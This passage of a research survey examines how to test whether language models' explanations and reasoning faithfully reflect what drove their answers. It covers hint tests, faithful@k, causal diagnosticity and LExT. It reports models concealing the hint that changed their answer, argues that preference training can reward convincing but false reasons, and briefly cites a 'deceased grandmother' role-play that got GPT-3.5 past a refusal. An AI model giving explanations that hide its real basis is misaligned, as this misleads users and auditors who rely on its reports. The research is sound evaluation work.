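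To separate the two, they introduce a measure called faithful@k, which is the chance that at least one of k attempts mentions the hint. If a model switches to the hinted answer in n samples and mentions the hint in c of them, then for that question

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The final score is the average over all questions. Their reasoning is that if the model is merely leaving things out, further attempts should eventually bring the hint to the surface. If it is genuinely unfaithful, further attempts shouldn't help.

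The test used 128 samples per question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was a black square or attached data, extra attempts made little difference for any of these three models. Qwen3 32B, a larger reasoning model, improved with extra attempts on all three kinds of hint.

The rise with k is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose the loan model approves an application because of the note in 40 samples and mentions the note in 4 of them. Then faithful@1 is 10%, but

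faithful@16 = 1 − C(36, 16) / C(40, 16) = 0.88.

The measure can never fall as k grows, and it rises steeply even when only one explanation in ten mentions the note. Zaman and Srivastava consider the objection that they are selecting the rare faithful attempts. They reply that chance alone would produce similar growth for every kind of hint, but they found flat lines for black squares and attached data. However, a line will also look flat if the model almost never mentions the hint. If one explanation in a thousand mentioned it, the measure would reach only about 1.6% with 16 attempts.

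The paper also attributes much of the apparent unfaithfulness to tight limits on the length of the reasoning, but the experiment varied the number of attempts instead. An applicant or auditor normally reads one explanation, so faithful@1 is the relevant figure for them.

A further experiment asked how much of the hint's influence passes through the reasoning. If p(question, reasoning) is the probability of the hinted answer, the two effects are:

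- direct effect = p(question with hint, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning);
- indirect effect = p(original question, reasoning written with hint) − p(original question, original reasoning).

For the loan, the probability of approval might be 0.10 at first, 0.30 when the experimenters add only the note, and 0.45 when they add only the reasoning that the model wrote after seeing the note. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect 0.35. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three smaller models, even though the reasoning never mentioned the hint. In some cases, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect.

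As Zaman and Srivastava argue, this is good evidence that the reasoning is more than a justification added afterwards. It is still a concern, because it means the note can change the decision through sentences about a steady job and manageable debts, which a reader has no reason to suspect.

Whether to call this "incomplete" or "unfaithful" depends partly on how much an explanation has to include. The loan model doesn't need to list every minor influence, but in a hint test the missing factor is the one that changed the answer. A lender that left such a factor out of a refusal notice would probably be omitting a principal reason, so the distinction makes little difference to the bank.

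Another weakness of the paper is the LLM judge used to decide whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Its labels matched the researchers' own 80% of the time, but it found only 31% of the chains of thought that acknowledged the hint. Some chains of thought counted as failures may therefore have acknowledged it. But the researchers' conclusions held when they repeated the filler and unlearning tests using only chains of thought that contained no wording from the hint.

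### Training towards one test

If two tests measure the same property, training a model to do better on one should improve its score on the other. Sun and colleagues tried this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of questions. They had each model write several chains of thought for every question, scored the chains on one metric, and trained the model on the highest-scoring chain, either alone or contrasted with the lowest-scoring one. Then they measured the trained model on the other metrics.

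| Trained towards | Measured on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four corruption tests | Unlearning | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Corruption tests and CC-SHAP, OpenBookQA | 24 of 30 |
| Unlearning | Corruption tests and CC-SHAP, LogiQA | 23 of 25 |
| One corruption test | The other corruption tests, OpenBookQA | 45 of 72 |
| One corruption test | The other corruption tests, LogiQA | 51 of 72 |

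If the metrics were unrelated, about half of the cases (36 of 72) would improve by chance. Gains therefore carried over fairly reliably between the corruption tests and unlearning, but only somewhat more often than chance from one corruption test to another. This is surprising because the corruption tests resemble each other much more than they resemble unlearning.

Paraphrasing accounts for some of the disagreement between tests. When Sun and colleagues trained models to react to added mistakes, the paraphrasing score got worse in 8 of 12 cases. A model does well on the added-mistakes test by changing its answer and on the paraphrasing test by keeping it. GPT-2's scores showed the most extreme form of this conflict. The researchers also merged two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one trained for early answering and one for filler. The merged model's early answering score roughly tripled, from 0.12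 to 0.38, but its paraphrasing score moved further from the ideal of 0, from −0.022 to −0.040.

The count of improvements also leaves out their size, and most were small. Training towards one corruption test raised scores on the others by less than 0.02 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. On OpenBookQA, training towards the filler test raised the unlearning score by only 0.040, but that was about 83% of the gain from training directly on unlearning.

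Some of the shared gains may not be specific to faithfulness either. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose in every configuration. After reading the chains of thought, the researchers attributed most of the gains shared by several corruption tests to reasoning that better fitted the final answer. Before training, one model chose a spa trip as the way to improve health while arguing that spas are mostly about appearance and stress relief. After training, its reasoning supported its choice. A model that stops contradicting itself would probably do better on many tests, whether or not it revealed more of what drove its answers.

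Sun and colleagues left the hint test out of their study because Young had shown that its results depend heavily on how the scorer identifies an acknowledgement. It is therefore unclear whether training on any of these metrics would make a model more likely to acknowledge a hint.

### Different properties or poor measurement?

The tests may disagree because they measure different properties that are all called faithfulness, or because they are all poor measures of the same property.

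Most of the researchers favour the view that the tests measure different properties. Sun, whose thesis includes the training study, concludes that the metrics measure different aspects of faithfulness and that researchers should use them together. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) introduces a test of whether certain features inside a model drive its answer. In a small comparison on one model, the new test's scores correlated at about 0.10 with tests that change the text, 0.25 with unlearning and 0.30 with a test that traces the model's internal circuits. The paper describes these weak correlations as expected, since the tests probe different dimensions.

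A new test that correlates weakly with existing tests may capture something they miss, but a test that produced random numbers would also correlate weakly with them. Low agreement is not evidence that a new test captures something new unless separate evidence shows that it captures anything at all.

Random error does have a limit on how much it can explain. If two tests measure properties whose true correlation is R, the correlation that researchers observe will be about

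r = R × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other),

where reliability runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no random error). Suppose both tests have a reliability of 0.5, which is poor. If they measured exactly the same property, their scores would still have a correlation of 0.5. To get down to 0.10, their reliability would also have to average about 0.10, which would make them almost useless. It is more likely that tests with a correlation of 0.10 are at least partly measuring different things.

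The formula covers only random error, though. Two tests meant to measure the same property can also disagree because of systematic faults, such as the side effects of unlearning or the use of mistakes too weak to matter.

The clearest sign of poor measurement is disagreement between tests meant to measure the same thing. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) divides faithfulness into three properties, one of which is necessity, and measures necessity in two ways. One method calculates how sensitive the answer is to small changes, and the other blocks part of the text from the model's attention. The researchers tried both methods on two models, having already predicted which would rank higher. The sensitivity method ranked the models as predicted, but the blocking method ranked them in the opposite order. Differences between properties can't explain this disagreement, because both methods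 were meant to measure necessity.

Faithfulness tests can disagree because they measure different things or because one of them is wrong, and the reason depends on which tests are compared. The hint test and the filler test measure different things, and they would still disagree if researchers carried out both perfectly. The same is true of paraphrasing the reasoning and adding a mistake to it. Much of the gap between Young's classifiers comes from two definitions of acknowledgement, but a judge that counts "expected format" as an acknowledgement has probably made an error.

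The bank's auditor would need to act differently under each reading. If the tests measure different properties, the auditor can choose the one that fits. Changing the postcode, for example, can reveal an influence that the explanation omits, and a good score on the filler test would not refute that finding. If tests of the same property disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and comparing them won't reveal which. Even if they agreed, they could share a fault. To check the tests, researchers need explanations that they already know to be faithful or unfaithful.

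## Can any test tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one?

Faithfulness tests can agree because they share a fault. For example, GPT-2 failed the early answering, filler and adding-a-mistake tests all for the same reason, that it hardly ever changed its answers. Sun and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their training study shows which metrics improve together but not which are valid.

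A faithfulness metric can be checked against pairs of explanations, one known to be faithful and the other known to be unfaithful, just as a thermometer can be checked in melting ice, whose temperature is known. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, did this for explanations that give every word a score, using random scores as the unfaithful explanation. A metric's diagnosticity is how often it scores the faithful explanation above the unfaithful one.

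Random words would not work to test a metric on unfaithful prose explanations. The metric could reject them simply because they make no sense, which would be little evidence that it can detect a fluent but false reason.

### Two reasons for the same answer

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, solved this problem by making two copies of a model give the same answer for different reasons. They call the method Causal Diagnosticity. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", it works like this:

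1. Edit one copy of the model so that it takes Rihanna to be a researcher, and another so that it takes Rihanna to be a lawyer. Both should answer "No".
2. Write an explanation to match each edit: "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer".
3. Have the metric score both explanations for the first copy. Only the one about a researcher is faithful to that copy, so it should score higher.
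4. Repeat this for many questions and count how often the metric prefers the faithful explanation.

If F is the metric, e is the faithful explanation in a pair and e′ is the unfaithful one, then

diagnosticity = (number of pairs in which F(e) > F(e′)) / (number of pairs).

A perfect metric scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.5. Both explanations are fluent and support the same answer, so neither fluency nor the answer distinguishes them.

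In the main experiments, the edit is just a sentence at the start of the prompt, such as "New Fact: Rihanna is a researcher", which stays there throughout the test. Zaman and Srivastava used four tasks:

| Task | Example question | One reason | Another reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | Rihanna is a researcher | Rihanna is a lawyer |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece as Paris is to which country? | Paris is the capital of France | Paris is a city in France |
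| Object counting | How many of these are fruits: countertop, grape, kiwifruit? | The grape and the kiwifruit are | The countertop and the kiwifruit are |
| Multi-hop reasoning (several steps) | Are more people today related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar? | Khan had seven children and Caesar three | Khan had eleven children and Caesar three |

### How to count a tie

The first version of the paper concluded that all the metrics often failed to beat chance. Simulatability did especially badly, scoring around 0.01 in most combinations of model and task. The version published in November 2025 puts its score near 0.50.

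The main reason for the change is how the two versions count ties. In the first version, a metric that gave both explanations the same score got no credit for that pair, as if it had preferred the unfaithful one. In the published version, a tie counts as half. If W, L and T are the shares of pairs that a metric gets right, gets wrong and ties on, the two scores are:

- first version: W;
- published version: W + T/2, which equals ½ + (W − L)/2.

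Suppose a metric gets 11 of 1,000 pairs right and 9 wrong, and ties on the other 980. It scores 11/1,000 = 0.011 by the first rule and (11 + 490)/1,000 = 0.501 by the second. The second score is more sensible because the metric is no better or worse than a coin toss. The first makes it look as though the metric nearly always picks the wrong explanation.

Simulatability ties so often because both explanations in a pair support the same answer. The form that Zaman and Srivastava tested checks whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer. "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer" both point to "No", so they help equally. A version that asks related questions might do better. A reader who believes Rihanna is a lawyer would expect a yes to "Does Rihanna have a law degree?", while one who believes she is a researcher probably wouldn't. The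 result for simulatability therefore doesn't count against the Normalized Simulatability Gain, which uses related questions.

Ties also affect the comparison between yes/no metrics and continuous ones. A yes/no metric can give only two scores, so it ties often, while a continuous one hardly ever does. The first version reported large gains from switching to continuous scores. These are its figures for Qwen 2.5 7B on fact-checking, along with the highest score that each yes/no metric could have reached if ties had counted as half:

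| Metric | Yes/no, ties count as nothing | Yes/no, highest possible if ties count as half | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.030 | 0.515 | 0.752 |
| Filler | 0.008 | 0.504 | 0.824 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.074 | 0.537 | 0.493 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.278 | 0.639 | 0.561 |

The continuous versions of early answering and filler are clearly better here, however ties are counted. For adding a mistake and paraphrasing, the continuous versions' whole advantage could come from how ties are counted. The published version makes a more careful claim, that continuous metrics are "generally more diagnostic" but can be sensitive to noise and to the choice of model.

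### Results of the published version

Zaman and Srivastava found that filler was the best metric overall. The standard version replaces every character of the explanation with three dots. They also tried a version that doesn't repeat the dots:

| Task | Qwen 2.5 7B, repeated dots | Gemma 2 9B, repeated dots | Qwen 2.5 7B, one set of dots | Gemma 2 9B, one set of dots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 0.828 | 0.893 | 0.948 | 0.928 |
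| Analogy | 0.561 | 0.810 | 0.786 | 0.962 |
| Object counting | 0.630 | 0.843 | 0.661 | 0.856 |
| Multi-hop reasoning | 0.682 | 0.585 | 0.742 | 0.765 |

CC-SHAP was much less consistent, with scores from 0.318 to 0.939. Most metrics were near chance on multi-hop reasoning, which has only 200 questions, so sampling error alone could move a score by about 0.07 either way.

In the first version, paraphrasing ranked as the most reliable metric, although the models and tasks were the same. Filler's score for Gemma on fact-checking was only 0.280 in that version. Counting ties as half could have raised it to 0.64 at most, so something else must have changed for it to reach 0.893.

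The most likely cause is the direction of the change in probability, which the first version ignored. An explanation got credit whether the dots made the model more or less sure of its answer. In one of the later worked examples, dots raise the probability from 0.85 to 0.95 and the explanation scores −0.11. Penalizing such a rise seems the better rule, since a model that becomes more sure without its explanation was presumably not relying on it.

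Even the improved result is less impressive than it looks. With this rule, the filler score is the probability of the answer given the explanation, minus its probability given the dots. If the same set of dots replaces each explanation and both explanations lead to the same answer, the second probability cancels out of the comparison, so the higher score simply goes to the explanation that makes the answer more probable. This would explain why stars, dashes and dollar signs gave almost the same scores as dots when they weren't repeated.

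A model that has just read "Rihanna is a researcher" will probably be less confident after reading that Rihanna is a lawyer. Filler's high score on fact-checking therefore shows that it can detect an explanation that conflicts with the prompt, which is much easier than detecting that an explanation has left something out.

Diagnosticity also doesn't account for the size of a win. Gemma's probabilities hardly changed under the filler and early answering tests, so many of the wins on Gemma may come from tiny differences. Zaman and Srivastava warn that some of the metrics may be too sensitive to minor noise.

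### Problems with the pairs

The method assumes that each edit works. If the bank told one copy of its loan model that it no longer lends in the applicant's postcode, that copy might still refuse the loan because of the debts. The benchmark would then label the explanation about debts unfaithful even though it was faithful.

As a check, Zaman and Srivastava measured how well the edited model predicted each explanation, assuming it would predict the faithful one better. This held for nearly every pair in the fact-checking task, but for fewer than half in the analogy task. The models had probably learned the capitals of well-known countries too thoroughly for the edits to replace them.

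CC-SHAP's two extreme scores, 0.318 for Qwen and 0.939 for Gemma, both come from the analogy task, so neither is good evidence about CC-SHAP. Another flaw in the task is that the faithful explanation always says that a place is a city in a country, while the unfaithful one always says that it is the capital. A metric that reacted to this wording could score very high or very low without detecting anything about the model's reasoning. The fact-checking task mostly avoids this problem because its two explanations share a sentence pattern.

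The explanations in the main experiments are also synthetic, meaning that the researchers prepared them to match the edits instead of having the edited models write them. The first version of the paper reported what happened to Qwen's fact-checking scores without this help, and when the researchers used a method called MEMIT to edit the model's parameters instead of its prompt:

| Metric | Edit in the prompt, prepared explanations | Edit in the parameters, prepared explanations | Edit in the prompt, model's own explanations |
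|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.484 | 0.504 |
| Filler | 0.824 | 0.459 | 0.475 |

Both metrics fell to about chance each time. Some edits to the parameters may have failed, the models' own explanations didn't always mention the edit, and the figures predate the changes to the scoring. But the figures suggest that the good results may not carry over to explanations a model writes about knowledge from its training.

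Zaman and Srivastava were more reassured because the two editing methods' fact-checking scores had a correlation of 0.91. That figure depends almost entirely on simulatability and the word-insertion test, which almost never rated the faithful explanation as better and so scored close to 0 under both methods. Across the other six sets of scores, the correlation is about −0.37.

Most experiments used models with 7 or 9 billion parameters. The first version also tested four of the metrics on Qwen models with 32 and 72 billion parameters and found no clear trend. As the model grew, the score for paraphrasing improved from 0.741 to 0.936 on object counting but fell from 0.711 to 0.396 on analogies.

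Some metrics don't fit the method. The word-insertion test grades a new explanation, written for the edited question, rather than either of the two in the pair. Hint tests and the concept test by Matton and colleagues have the same problem, so Causal Diagnosticity can't validate the tests most likely to reveal the effect of the postcode.

Other metrics could be used only in a modified form. In the original version of the test that adds a mistake, the model continues its reasoning after the error. Here, a helper model replaced one word with an opposite to make the text nonsensical, producing phrases such as "Tokyo is a city in desert". A poor score may reflect the edit rather than the idea behind the test, as with the weak mistakes in other studies.

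The unfaithful explanations in these pairs also give the wrong reason, whereas the loan model's explanation leaves a reason out. To check whether a metric can detect an omission, researchers would need a copy of the model known to use both the debts and the postcode, with one explanation that mentions both and another that mentions only the debts. None of the four tasks includes such a pair.

### Known effects

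In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) instead built known causes into the texts that a model reads. One of their three datasets is about screening job applicants. A program first chooses an applicant's gender, education, work experience and other characteristics, following rules the researchers wrote. GPT-4o then turns these into a personal statement of about 300 words. The researchers also give it some invented personal details and a template based on a real statement, to keep the writing varied and realistic.

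The program then changes one characteristic, computes what else would change under the rules, and has GPT-4o write the statement again with the same template and personal details. The model under study makes a prediction from each version, and the difference between the two predictions is the effect that a faithful explanation should report.

The researchers tested methods that score the importance of each characteristic. Their main new measure, order-faithfulness, checks whether a method ranks the effects correctly:

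order-faithfulness = share of comparisons between two changes in which the explanation and the measured effects agree on the order.

Suppose changing the postcode on a loan form lowers the probability of refusal by 0.40, changing the debts lowers it by 0.30 and changing the income lowers it by 0.20. An explanation that ranks debts first, income second and postcode last puts only one of the three pairs in the right order, debts above income, so it scores 0.33.

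The best method scored 0.74 on average across five models and three datasets, where guessing would give about 0.5. It estimates the effect of a change by finding a similar existing text that already has the new characteristic and comparing the model's predictions for the two texts. Methods that had a language model rewrite the text scored 0.49, although they had scored highest on CEBaB, an earlier collection of restaurant reviews.

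People wrote the altered reviews in CEBaB by editing the originals. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well there because they are good at imitating such edits. If so, the earlier ranking partly reflected similarity to human editing, just as comparing an explanation with a human-written one measures plausibility.

The result also raises some doubt about metrics that use rewritten questions to determine what an explanation should have mentioned, including the one by Matton and colleagues. However, the two studies measure different effects. Matton and colleagues try to change one fact and keep everything else the same, whereas changing an applicant's gender in the job dataset may also change their education and work experience, because the rules link them. The effect attributed to gender can therefore come from a better degree. An explanation that cited the degree would be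 accurate, but it could score lower when compared with the known effects because it left out gender.

A test of faithfulness has to compare an explanation with the model's own behaviour, since the model may not follow the rules that produced the data. In a dataset about violence against nurses, age had an effect of 1.154 under those rules but 0.300 on GPT-4o's predictions. An explanation that called age a major factor would be right about the data but would exaggerate age's influence on GPT-4o.

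*LIBERTy* doesn't test free-prose explanations. It could help validate a metric that extracts the characteristics an explanation mentions and compares them with their effects, since the effects would come from controlled changes. It could not show whether the metric had extracted those characteristics correctly, or whether a sentence described how the model combined two of them. Its texts are also synthetic, which is why Toker and colleagues call their reference "silver" rather than gold.

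### Expected rankings and human labels

When researchers can't build in a known answer, they sometimes test metrics against an expected one. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* compared metrics on two models, one of which was expected to be more faithful. The difference between the models was statistically significant on every metric, but one metric ranked them in the opposite order to the one expected. That metric compares a model's answers with and without its reasoning, and in a later experiment its scores depended strongly on how uncertain the model was about the answer.

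The wrong ranking is useful evidence against the metric that produced it, provided the prediction was right. A correct ranking is weaker evidence for a metric, because one that ranked the two models at random would be right half the time.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses human labels instead. Two experts in language models' reasoning labelled chains of thought from four models as faithful or unfaithful. For the unfaithful ones, they also recorded the kind of fault and, where possible, the steps responsible. The models wrote these chains of thought themselves, whereas Causal Diagnosticity uses prepared explanations.

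Labels like these can also be misread. Angdembay and colleagues found that the documentation for the benchmark they used had swapped the two codes for chains of thought that led to wrong answers with the two for chains that led to right ones. They worked out the correct meanings by comparing the models' answers with the answer key and reproducing the benchmark's published accuracy figures. The labels themselves were unaffected, but anyone who followed the documentation would have drawn the wrong conclusions about how faithfulness relates to accuracy.

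Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judges of faithfulness applies here too, since the experts see only what the model wrote. Their labels can be used to test whether a metric detects a step that doesn't follow or a conclusion that contradicts the reasoning. But a metric that correctly flagged the missing postcode in the loan model's reasoning would probably score lower, because its result wouldn't match the experts' labels.

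## Can an explanation do well on one property and badly on another?

An explanation can combine plausibility, faithfulness and robustness in any way. All three come in degrees, but treating each as a simple yes or no gives eight combinations, and the loan model could produce every one of them:

| Plausible | Faithful | Robust | What the loan model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Decides on debts and income, and always says so |
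| Yes | No | Yes | Decides on the postcode, but always blames the debts |
| Yes | No | No | Decides on the postcode, but blames the debts one time and a new job the next |
| Yes | Yes | No | Decides on debts or on income depending on the form's layout, and reports each correctly |
| No | Yes | Yes | Decides on the postcode, and always says so |
| No | Yes | No | Decides on the postcode or on the font depending on the form's layout, and reports each correctly |
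| No | No | Yes | Decides on the debts, but always blames the applicant's first name |
| No | No | No | Decides on the debts, but gives a different absurd reason each time |

An explanation can be faithful but not robust only if the model itself is erratic, or if there are several reasons for its output and the explanation gives a different one each time.

Researchers have observed some of these combinations more clearly than others. GPT-4o's explanations about the bake sale were stable but unfaithful, since they never mentioned the effect of wealth. Most readers would probably find them convincing, although nobody rated them.

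Agarwal and colleagues give an example that is fairly convincing but neither faithful nor stable. A model had to say whether "David Silva took a throw in" was a plausible sentence. It chose option B, "plausible", because throw-ins are common in football. With the two options swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", because midfielders like Silva don't usually take throws. Either reason might satisfy someone who knows little about football, but neither mentions the order of the options, the only thing that had changed. (One pair of answers could also differ by chance.)

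The hint tests produced explanations that were faithful but unconvincing. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote that a black square next to an option had influenced its answer. This was probably true, but few people would consider the square a good reason for choosing an answer. At the bottom of the table, *LExT* reports a medical model whose whole explanation was "If you were a chatbot, how would you respond?"

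It is harder to confirm that an erratic model's explanations are faithful, because a researcher has to show that the explanation changed along with the basis for the decision. The case in the first row is also hard to confirm, because nobody can test every possible cause.

### Does training for plausibility reduce faithfulness?

A single explanation can be plausible and unfaithful even if the two properties usually go together. Agarwal and colleagues make a stronger claim, that efforts to make explanations more plausible may make them less faithful. Their argument has three steps:

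1. Language models learn from trillions of words of human writing, so their explanations sound human by default.
2. Developers then train them on human feedback. People rate the responses, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. A rater rewards an explanation for being coherent, which amounts to rewarding plausibility.
3. This aim could conflict with producing faithful explanations.

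The first two steps are convincing, and Jacovi and Goldberg's point about human judges supports them, since a rater can't see what caused an answer. But these steps only show that training doesn't directly reward faithfulness. For training to reduce it, raters would have to prefer a false reason to the true one. That could easily happen with the loan model. If its explanations sometimes correctly cite the postcode and sometimes cite the debts instead, raters will probably prefer the ones about debts, and training will teach the model to stop mentioning the postcode. But training could also teach the model to base its decisions on the debts, which would make the same explanation faithful.

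Agarwal and colleagues support the claim with examples, some of them hypothetical, rather than by training a model and measuring its faithfulness before and after. In one example, a model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy from the day of the week of the appointment, but its explanation lists white blood cells and serotonin, which a doctor would have no reason to question.

Another example uses real output from GPT-3.5. The model refused to explain how to make napalm, and said that the important words in the request were "produce" and "napalm". But it complied when the user asked it to play a deceased grandmother who had worked in a napalm factory. Agarwal and colleagues infer that the word "napalm" can't have been the basis for the refusal. That doesn't quite follow, because the word may have caused the refusal and the story may have outweighed it in the second request. Neither example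 shows that training made the explanations less faithful.

They also argue that some users don't need faithfulness. A student who asks for the value of 5! will learn more from 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 than from being told that the model memorised the answer. This is true, but the student wants to know how to work out a factorial, not why the model produced 120. The worked solution is useful for teaching the method even if it doesn't explain how the model got its answer.

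### Evidence from tuned models

Yeo and colleagues provide some evidence against a trade-off. They compared three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, each in its original version and in a version with alignment tuning. Their metric, Causal Faithfulness, uses activation patching and runs from −1 to 1. The tuned version scored higher in all nine comparisons:

| Questions | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion |
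|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E (everyday knowledge) | 0.13 → 0.25 | 0.18 → 0.39 | 0.34 → 0.37 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.08 → 0.11 | 0.26 → 0.41 | 0.34 → 0.39 |
| ComVE (illogical statements) | −0.06 → 0.44 | 0.24 → 0.40 | 0.39 → 0.51 |

GPT-4o rated the plausibility of the explanations for e-SNLI and ComVE. Models that gave more plausible explanations also tended to give more faithful ones, especially on ComVE. Yeo and colleagues urge caution because the sample was small, and with six models a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. In addition, one of the six statements GPT-4o rated was that the explanation accurately described how the model works, which GPT-4o could not check.

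The result for faithfulness depends partly on the metric. Tuning made the largest model less faithful on all three sets of questions according to CC-SHAP, a metric that Yeo and colleagues distrust because of its unnatural inputs. The model's score fell from 0.40 to 0.15 on CoS-E, from 0.62 to 0.54 on e-SNLI and from 0.82 to 0.76 on ComVE.

The comparison also changes several things at once. The original models saw three worked examples in each prompt, and the tuned ones saw none. The tuned models were usually more accurate, and the original models may have been bad at following an instruction to explain themselves. Tuning could therefore have improved both properties by making the models more competent, even if raters' preferences also pushed them towards convincing but false reasons. The study makes it seem less likely that ordinary tuning ruins faithfulness overall, but it can't show whether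 rewarding plausibility more heavily would reduce faithfulness.

### Compressed models

Quantization can also show whether the properties change together, because it compresses a model without training it to sound better or worse. Wang and colleagues tested six models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, each at full precision and in several versions that stored its numbers in 4 or 8 bits.

Compression had small effects on average. Automatic measures of explanation quality fell by up to 4.4% and faithfulness by up to 3.9%, while people's ratings fell by up to 8.5%. But individual explanations changed more than these averages suggest. On the hint test, 8.5% of explanations went from faithful to unfaithful after compression and 4.7% went the other way, so about 13% changed status even though the share of faithful explanations fell by less than 4 points.

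In the user study, people rated explanations from three of the models and three compressed versions of each. They rated the compressed version's explanations as less trustworthy in eight of the nine comparisons and less coherent in seven. The average trust rating was 3.42 out of 5 at full precision and 3.05 after compression.

The measures did not move together reliably. These are the e-SNLI results for Qwen 2.5 72B, the largest model in the study (GPTQ and AWQ are compression methods):

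| Version | Trust rating | Similarity to human explanations (BARTScore) | Hint test | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 3.38 | −6.52 | 95.6% | 0.876 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 3.21 | −6.52 | 96.4% | 0.875 |
| GPTQ, 8 bits | 2.97 | −6.55 | 96.4% | 0.880 |
| AWQ | 2.92 | −6.52 | 95.6% | 0.875 |

People trusted the compressed models' explanations less, although neither faithfulness measure got noticeably worse. The similarity scores hardly changed either, so trust and similarity gave different results even though both are related to plausibility. AWQ preserved explanation quality best overall by the automatic measures, but its explanations got the lowest average trust rating (2.82) of the three compression methods.

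After 4-bit GPTQ compression, Qwen 2.5 14B's score on the hint test fell from 90.0% to 41.8% on e-SNLI, while its similarity to human explanations barely changed (−6.52 to −6.59). Anyone who checked only the quality of the text would have missed the drop, as would anyone who checked only the CC-SHAP score, which rose from 0.819 to 0.895.

An unchanged answer passes this version of the hint test, so the compressed model may have become much more likely to change its answers in response to hints, rather than less likely to disclose their influence. The four other compressed versions of the same model scored between 89% and 93%, so something may also have been wrong with this version.

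Wang and colleagues suggest why quality and faithfulness might respond differently. The quality of a text depends on the exact probability of every word, which small errors in the stored numbers can disturb. Faithfulness depends more on the model's boundary between one answer and another, which may stay in much the same place in a large model. They haven't tested this idea, and it fits the results for the 72-billion-parameter model but not those for the 14-billion-parameter one.

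### The LExT score

If the properties can come apart, someone comparing models has to decide how much each one matters. *LExT* (short for Language Explanation Trustworthiness) avoids that decision by merging plausibility and faithfulness into one score. The plausibility half has two parts:

- Correctness compares the explanation with an expert's, using embedding similarity and the share of its medical terms that also appear in the expert's version.
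- Consistency measures how much that similarity varies when the model answers the same question five times, or answers three rewordings of it. The score is 1 minus the variance.

The score takes shared medical terms into account because embedding similarity alone rated poor explanations too highly. A meaningless passage about a "testbed" had a similarity of 0.88 to an expert's explanation of pain relief for broken ribs. It shared no medical terms with the expert's version, so its final score was 0.

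Consistency is a measure of robustness, but it makes up half of the plausibility score, so a model can raise that score by repeating itself. A model that was never correct but always consistent would score about 0.5 for plausibility. Consistency also hardly distinguishes one model from another. The six models in the study had consistency scores between 0.964 and 0.999. If four explanations had a similarity of 0.87 to the expert's and a fifth was gibberish with a similarity of 0.32, the variance would be only 0.048, and the model would still score 0.95 for consistency.

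The faithfulness half has three parts:

- Question answering: a larger model writes questions based on the explanation, and the original model says whether the explanation contains the answers.
- Counterfactual stability: the larger model rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer, and the original model passes if it switches.
- Contextual faithfulness: the model names five key words, and the experimenters remove them. It passes if it then says that it lacks the information to answer.

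The loan model could pass the second test without revealing anything about the postcode. If someone rewrites its explanation to say that the debts are low, the model may well approve the loan. The third test is more likely to expose the problem. If the model names "debts" and "income" as key words but still refuses the loan without them, its decision must depend on something else.

The published faithfulness scores don't seem to include all three parts. In 11 of the 12 results, the score is the average of the last two alone. Including the first part, question answering, would lower Llama 3 8B's score on one set of questions from 0.58 to 0.46.

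If P is plausibility and F is faithfulness, the combined score is

T = (P + F) / 2 − (P − F)² / (2(P + F)).

The first term is the ordinary average of the two scores, and the second is a penalty for the gap between them. Putting both terms over the same denominator gives ((P + F)² − (P − F)²) / (2(P + F)), which simplifies to 2PF / (P + F). This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower score.

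The study tested three general models and three medical ones on questions about pain treatment (QPain) and medical research (PubMedQA). These are the results for two general models and for MMed-Llama3, the medical model with the highest combined scores:

| Questions | Model | Plausibility | Faithfulness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPain | Llama 3 8B | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| QPain | Gemma 7B | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
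| QPain | MMed-Llama3 8B | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| PubMedQA | Llama 3 8B | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| PubMedQA | Gemma 7B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| PubMedQA | MMed-Llama3 8B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Gemma had the most plausible explanations on both sets of questions, but its combined score ranged from 0.36 to 0.69. Nearly all of the difference came from faithfulness, and much of that from contextual faithfulness, on which Gemma scored 0 for QPain and 0.47 for PubMedQA. A hospital that saw only the combined scores would not know that contextual faithfulness had such a large effect.

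### Explanations as worked examples

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* used only the faithfulness half of the LExT score. It mainly tested whether a model answers better when its prompt contains six worked examples with explanations. The explanations came from the model itself, another model or, for two sets of questions, people.

The study can't show whether faithfulness metrics rank these three types of explanation in the same order, because it only measured the faithfulness of the models' own. It ranked the types by accuracy instead, and the order depended on the questions:

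| Questions | No explanations | Model's own | Written by people | Written by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA (everyday knowledge) | 79.1% | 75.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 72.4% | 71.1% | 72.6% | 70.1% |

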